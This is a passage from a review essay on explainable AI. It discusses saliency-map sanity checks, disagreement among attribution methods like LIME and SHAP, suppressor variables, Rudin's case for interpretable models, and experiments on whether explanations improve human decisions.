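They also argued that a faithful map should stay similar when some layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so the lake should get a low score whether the upper layers are trained or random. In networks with shortcuts that carry signals past a layer, randomising that layer may also barely change the output.

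Their own comparison used occlusion. They covered the highest-scoring patches of an image with a blurred copy and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, almost reversing the 2018 ranking.

The argument about lower layers does not explain Guided Backpropagation's failure in the original experiment, since its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. The occlusion result is compatible with that failure, because a good classifier usually relies on the object in the picture, so a method that outlines objects might predict the effect of covering them without depending on the network at all. Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, but their objections weaken the case for using the test to rank methods, or to reject one based on a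 few datasets.

Researchers still use the test, and some have adapted it to sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps from a new type of image classifier. The maps changed a great deal after scrambling, and the paper takes this as evidence that the model uses the highlighted regions. The test can't show that, because maps of random noise would have changed too.

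### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 were familiar with methods disagreeing about the same prediction. The interviewees expected different methods to pick out the same top features, in roughly the same order and with the same signs, but not to give the same scores, since LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial.

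The researchers then measured disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and four gradient methods. One of their six measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

For a neural network that rated the risk of criminal defendants from seven facts about each, the explanations from 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods agreed more when the researchers only counted how many top-five features each pair shared, partly because any two lists of five features chosen from seven share at least three.

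Agreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. On images, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations of the defendant model's predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When KernelSHAP was one of the pair, people chose it about two-thirds of the time. That preference would affect defendants only if someone used such explanations in court, but the interviewees did use these methods at work.

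Explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong. Methods that agree can also share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it. Users would then see fewer conflicts, but they would still need evidence that the shared explanation was right. Users can also be deceived deliberately, since Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations to hide what a model does.

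### A feature that helps without predicting anything

To check the methods against a right answer, researchers need data whose structure they know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case on examples small enough to work out by hand. Here is a version of one.

Let z and d be independent random quantities, each with a mean of zero. The target is y = z, and the model has two inputs:

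x₁ = z + d  
x₂ = d

The input x₁ is the target y plus interference, and x₂ is the interference alone. Since d is independent of z, x₂ by itself doesn't help predict y. But the best model, f = x₁ − x₂, uses x₂ to remove the interference and predicts y exactly. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress interference in another input.

For example, if z = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. If SHAP treats the inputs of a linear model as independent, each input's score is its weight times its distance from its mean. The score of x₁ is 1 × (4 − 0) = 4, and the score of x₂ is −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. The scores add up to 1, the correct output, but x₂ has a large negative score even though it has no relation to the target.

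*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a realistic example of a suppressor. A model predicts a disease from a blood marker, x₁, whose normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, but a model that also knows the patient's sex, the suppressor, can correct for the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk. The researchers built artificial images on the same principle and found that most of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

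That experiment used particular data. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived formulas for the outputs of popular methods in a two-input problem with correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

A common test of faithfulness, which removes a high-scoring feature and looks for a drop in the model's accuracy, would not catch the problem. Removing x₂ makes the model less accurate, so its score of −3 passes the test. Being able to read the formula x₁ − x₂ doesn't help either. Haufe and colleagues point out that people misread the weights of simple models in the same way.

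### Which question the score answers

A defender of SHAP can reply that −3 is right. The model subtracts x₂, so its output falls by one when x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays the same. An explanation that left this out would be false. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including two of SHAP's inventors, make the general case for this reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that each version of the Shapley value suits a different purpose.

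For a refused loan, they want scores that are true to the model. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a US lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both versions of SHAP. They then set the top features to their average values, one at a time, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that treats features as independent. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model that version's score is the change in the prediction when a feature is set to its average. The test also measured only the model's prediction, not whether applicants who made such changes would be more likely to repay.

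For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer scores that are true to the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When several genes vary together, a model may use only one of them. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations spreads credit across the group, and it identified more of the 40 genes. But it can also credit a feature the model never uses. In another of their examples, it gave a score to body mass index in a model of death risk that did not have it as an input.

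This version still has the suppressor problem. Suppose z and d are normally distributed with equal variance. If we know only that x₁ = 4, we split it evenly between z and d and expect an output of 2. If we know only x₂, we expect 0, and if we know both, the output is 1. So x₂ changes the expected output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second. Its score is the average, −0.5, which is closer to zero than −3 but still not zero.

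| Question about x₂ when z = 1 and d = 3 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does the output change if x₂ goes from its average to 3 and x₁ stays fixed? | −3 |
| How much does learning x₂ change the expected output, averaged over both orders? | −0.5 |
| Does x₂ on its own help to predict the target? | No |
| Would altering x₂ in the world alter the target? | No |

All four answers are correct, so the dispute is about which of them people need. An engineer who wants to know whether the model can do without x₂ needs the −3, a doctor looking for risk factors needs the third answer, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs the fourth. SHAP's defenders are right that the score describes the model, but Haufe and colleagues are also right that people often read it as a statement about the world. The LIME paper encouraged this reading by suggesting that a doctor could judge a flu diagnosis by checking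 which symptoms had high scores.

An auditor could make a similar mistake about discrimination. A high score for sex in a hiring model does not by itself show whether the model is favouring one sex or removing a difference between the sexes from some other input.

One response is to score each feature only by its own relation to the target, which would give x₂ a score of zero, but this misses features that are predictive only in combination. If the target is whether two coin tosses match, neither toss predicts it alone, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, therefore add causal knowledge to try to remove suppressors while keeping features that work in combination.

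Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading, so a big breakfast makes a high reading less alarming. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes. The new version calculates what would happen if someone set the blood-sugar level directly, which cuts its link to breakfast, and the carbohydrate score drops to zero. This method requires the user to supply a diagram of what causes what, which often can't be worked out from the data alone, as Karimi's work on causal models also found.

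### Weaknesses in the methods people use now

The 2018 experiments used image classifiers that are now old, so their results for particular methods are mainly of historical interest. The suppressor problem is still current, and Haufe and colleagues list LIME, both versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that credit suppressors. They also report that saliency maps still often resemble the output of edge detectors.

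Suppressors also occur in non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a non-linear problem in which gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP generally all assign importance to a suppressor. It proposes a fix called PatternLocal, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output near the input being explained. In the example above, x₂ = d does not vary with the output z, so a score of this kind would be zero. Haufe and colleagues accept that such methods avoid crediting suppressors under well-defined conditions.

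SHAP has continued to gain users despite the criticism. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews examples of misleading SHAP scores in classification and regression models. It adds that the problem is worse in practice because the software only approximates Shapley values.

Disagreement between methods is also likely to last, because it follows from their definitions. Sarpong and Commey trace it to choices such as the baseline image, how missing features are filled in and the size of LIME's neighbourhood, and they argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. Theorists have also proved that no method can meet certain reasonable requirements all at once. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind any published attribution. Readers could then work out what the score measures, but not whether that was the right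 thing to measure for the task.

Attribution is now a modest part of research but is widely used in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 18% of the conference papers they surveyed concerned feature attribution or saliency maps. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned, 71% had used feature attribution, and respondents named 16 techniques. About half had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it suggests that many people still choose these tools much as they did in 2022.

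## From 2019: the case for replacing explanations with simple models or better testing

Some critics proposed alternatives to fixing the flaws in explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. In 2021, three medical AI researchers, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, proposed that health care rely on thorough testing of each system instead of explanations of its individual outputs.

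### An explanation that differs from the model

Rudin mainly criticised the practice of fitting a simpler model to the outputs of a black box and presenting the simpler model as the explanation.

1. If the simple model always computed exactly what the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. So as long as people need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.
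3. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.
4. People who don't know whether the explanation in front of them is correct cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

A bank could partly answer this by running both models on the refused applicant and discarding the explanation if the outputs differ. But two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

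The argument does not cover every post-hoc explanation. If a bank says that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, it is making one claim about its network, which it can check by running the network with that income. Rudin instead objects that such counterfactuals don't help people take account of facts outside the data. A loan officer who knows something relevant about an applicant still can't tell how much it should change the score.

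### Three rules and COMPAS

To show what could replace COMPAS, Rudin printed a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

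An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error.

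COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and court staff sometimes mistype them. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. With the rule list, a judge can see what is missing, and a defendant can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women and object to it.

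However, COMPAS is a poor example of a complicated model. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts do not need to buy a secret score, but it does not show that a few rules can match a large neural network. CORELS also learned its rules from Broward County data, which may have given them an advantage there. Rudin cites better evidence for the general claim from other work, in which interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

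The FICO credit competition also supports replacing explanations with simple models, because interpretable models there were about as accurate as black boxes. The organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one team entered an interpretable additive model and won a prize.

Rudin suggested that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The main obstacle may be commercial, since a company can't easily charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril was still making this point in November 2026, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (2026).

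### When many models fit equally well

Rudin also has a theory of why short models so often do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data with nearly the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

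{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the amount of extra error that somebody is willing to accept.

Two conditions guarantee that this set contains a simple model. First, the set must contain some good model and every other model within a certain distance of it. Second, the simpler class, such as short decision trees, must be flexible enough to have a member within that distance of any complex model. The simple model is then almost as accurate as the best one, but searching for the best short model can take an impractical amount of computing.

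Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes the set of about equally accurate models large. If people with identical records sometimes repay a loan and sometimes default, no model can predict every case, and many models have about the same error. Image recognition lacks this kind of noise, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

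Semenova and colleagues tested part of the theory on 52 public datasets. They let decision trees grow deeper, or gave polynomials more terms, and tracked the error of the best model. In every dataset the error fell at first and then levelled off. But they only compared trees with larger trees and polynomials with larger polynomials, so a neural network could still have done better than any of them.

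*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to look for a simple model. If several standard methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, described a case like this to Breiman in 2001. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman considered the case an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm.

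Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. A bank's model might reject an applicant whom another model, just as accurate and readable, would have approved. The bank can explain the rejection truthfully, but the explanation does not show why the bank should have used that model instead of the other.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Lipton wrote about came from a US project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression,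 a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77.

A separate program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose because patients with asthma had received intensive care. The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at lower risk than they were. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

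In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible interpretable model, called a GA²M, of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the expected outcome on a transformed scale. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart that does the same for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 charts. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. They also tried the method on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

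| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The new model had learned the asthma pattern, and its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. A doctor could delete or redraw such a curve. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and suspects that the old neural network had learned all these patterns without anyone noticing. Caruana does not regard the patterns as errors in themselves, because an insurer predicting deaths under existing treatment should keep them, though a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove them.

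Reading the model was not enough, because doctors also had to recognise that the asthma pattern was dangerous and explain how it arose. Asthma was an easy case, but someone looking through 56 charts might accept a less surprising pattern that was just as harmful. For lung disease and chest pain, even the researchers only suspected that better care was the cause.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

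Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. For predicting a number, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, which are a newer version of Caruana's models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. No method was consistently best for predicting categories, so a developer would have to try several. The paper did not test black boxes, but it cites work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

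*XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three. The network beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets.

But boosted trees are no longer the most accurate black boxes for tables. TabPFN, a transformer like those used in language models, can make predictions from a new table without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025) reports that such models typically gain two to four percentage points over boosted trees. If the best interpretable models only match boosted trees, they may now be a few points behind the best black boxes.

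This challenges Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. The averages don't refute her claim, since the gains may come mostly from tables with little noise. Researchers would need to compare TabPFN with a carefully fitted interpretable model on problems such as credit and reoffending to find out. Some researchers are also trying to make the new models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a similar network that outputs the curves of an additive model instead of predictions alone.

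For images, Rudin's best example in 2018 was a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. For example, it labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But they are less transparent than a rule list, because a neural network still computes the resemblance, and a user can't see whether it depends on colour, shape or something else. By 2025 Rudin accepted that extremely complex networks dominated vision and language.

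Rudin co-signed the 2026 position paper in which Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that large language models have no readable substitute, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. A lender can therefore follow Rudin's advice for credit scores but not for a customer-service chatbot.

### Validation instead of explanation

Many medical systems work on images, where interpretable models are hard to build. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations cannot reassure a doctor about a single patient either. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heat map highlights part of the lung. The map shows which region affected the output, but not which feature of the region mattered or whether that feature was a good reason for the diagnosis.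 The doctor has to guess, and will tend to guess something medically sensible, such as a cloudy patch in that region. But the network may have responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture that the X-ray machine produces.

Rudin had illustrated the same problem with a photograph of a dog. The heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

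A heat map may be even less useful when a network can do something doctors can't. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* concerns a network that infers a patient's sex from a recording of the heartbeat. Physicians who studied the heat maps could not name any part of the signal that the network consistently responded to. The maps may have been unclear partly because each recording lasted ten seconds and covered many beats.

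Ghassemi and colleagues wanted hospitals to validate systems rigorously instead, by measuring how well they work for different groups of patients and in different places. They still accepted that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models for bias. Ghassemi thought doctors needed to know when a model was likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data had included few patients like theirs.

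Others compare AI systems to drugs. McCoy and colleagues argued in 2021 that doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because operators need to understand how the machines can fail.

Performance figures may not be what doctors most want either. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical details and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output for the patient in front of them. The sample is small, but clinicians can't get that guidance directly from a heat map or an average accuracy figure.

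### What tests on past data miss

The asthma rule is also the best argument against relying on validation alone. Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on past records by learning the rule, so an accuracy test on those records would not have caught it. Data from a second hospital would not expose the problem either if that hospital treated asthma patients the same way.

Cinà and colleagues therefore call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They want every medical system thoroughly tested, but they also want developers to examine models first and drop those that rely on medically implausible patterns. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, so it makes sense to catch bad models early. An explanation might also suggest which patient characteristics a trial should balance between its groups.

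The asthma case supports interpretable models more directly than post-hoc explanations, because a readable set of rules exposed the problem. But Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed one X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" printed on the images. Reviews of medical AI also support using post-hoc explanations for the limited purpose of finding such errors. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes saliency maps as better at revealing that a model relies on the wrong thing than at explaining its decisions. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the example of a map that highlights tissue folds or scanner marks. Such a map is a good reason to investigate, but one that highlights the tumour is only weak evidence that the model works properly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic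 diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* says that explanations should never replace validation on new patients.

Cinà and colleagues go further and defend explanations of single outputs when the data come from health records. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor can judge whether it is sensible for a model to rely on a patient's glucose level and body mass index. This is a fair reply to an argument based on heat maps, but suppressor variables appear in health records too, so a high score for body mass index may only mean that the model is using it to correct another measurement.

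In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) compared three responses to opaque medical AI (post-hoc explanation, reliance on validation and interpretable design) and found interpretable design the most promising. Where no interpretable model exists, hospitals also have to watch for faults that appear after a system has passed its tests. Ghassemi gave the example of a new disease that makes an older model's predictions wrong. Cinà and colleagues hope that doctors who can see the reasons for each output will notice and report such faults, but that depends on whether people who see explanations catch more of a model's mistakes.

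## From 2020: experiments on whether explanations help people decide

Doctors who can see a model's reasons might catch more of its mistakes, or the reasons might persuade them to accept the mistakes. Only experiments with people can show which happens, and researchers seldom run them.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned evaluation by humans or users in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

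The true share must be higher, because the calculation treats the roughly 18,000 papers that nobody read as having no human evaluation. A paper could be among the 253 only if it had the word "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants". It would also have missed one of the field's best-known experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, whose abstract contains the phrase "user studies".

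Suh and colleagues answer that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. But their total also includes scientists who use explanation methods to make discoveries in their own data and may have no reason to run a user study.

The 11% figure from the ICML survey is higher partly because a language model answered a question about each paper, so the count didn't depend on how the abstract was worded. That survey also covered only three leading conferences. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers from top AI conferences included an evaluation with users. A reasonable estimate for the leading conferences is therefore a tenth to a fifth of papers, but nobody has a good figure for the whole field.

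Many of the 128 evaluations were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked people whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Such questions measure people's opinions of an explanation, which can differ from how well they decide when using it.

### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

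Some of the earliest large experiments tested the kind of model that Rudin recommends. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same flats, and the predictions were the same for all but one unusual flat, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

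In the first of the four experiments, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by Lipton's definition the model was easy to simulate. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because on ordinary flats the model predicted prices better than the participants did.

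The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, found the same thing. For a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

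Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect this happened because the extra numbers distracted people from noticing the bathrooms, as the last two experiments suggest. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the other, some participants saw a message saying that a flat had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

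The experiments show that people can miss the cause of an error even when it is in front of them, but the participants were members of the public who were new to the model. A loan officer who used the same scoring table every day might be less distracted. The researchers who found the asthma rule had time to study their model before anyone relied on it, so the experiments are not evidence against using readable models to find faults in advance.

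### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Several early studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in almost all of these studies the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

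Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or an expert chose words to highlight. For the LSAT questions, an expert wrote a short argument. Participants earned more for correct answers, with a bonus they could not get just by copying the AI.

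On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights explaining that answer reached 88%. That difference was not statistically significant, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious, so participants learned to be wary of the AI.

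They also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Having experts choose the highlighted words did not improve accuracy either, but participants liked it. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the experts' version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

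*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from an experiment in which each question had two possible answers. The AI's predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations didn't help them further.

### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who might be expected to do better with explanations than members of the public because they build models. They watched 11 of them look for faults in a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an interpretable model made of curves, like Caruana's, and five used SHAP on a set of boosted trees. Caruana was one of the researchers.

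The team had planted faults in the data like those that data scientists had described in interviews. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as poorly designed software might do when ages are missing. The model then predicted a spike in income at age 38.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit present-day use | 10 |
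| A few misclassified cases are too little to go on | 8 |
| Average age filled in for missing values | 4 |
| Two columns with the same information | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for weekly working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer under three different names | 1 |

The problem that most people noticed, the age of the data, can be found without an explanation tool. Participants had a printed tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the tool's charts showed. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much. Respondents leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones. More experienced data scientists did this less.

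Neither part of the research included a group without tools, so it can't show whether SHAP or the curves made people worse at finding faults. Four people spotted the false ages, which they might have missed in a plain table. The findings are stronger evidence of misuse. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts, which is much like choosing a method for its popularity.

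### Pooling 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. To combine different measures of performance, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

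People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and neither did seeing the AI's confidence, the simpler aid that explanations had failed to beat in Bansal's experiments.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, people scored 81% on photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

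The team suggests that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. Their result is a weak basis for that advice, because the experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Averaging the results also lumps together heat maps, written arguments and similar past cases. The results varied widely, and the team had too few experiments to check whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. We would expect a small average effect if some explanations helped people and others misled them.

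### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tried to predict which explanations would help. They assumed that people weigh the effort of thinking about a problem against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. Checking an explanation is then worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than solving the problem. In Bansal's LSAT task, checking an explanation meant reading and thinking through an argument, which may have been about as much work as answering the question.

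To vary the effort, they used mazes with four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong choices that people accepted.

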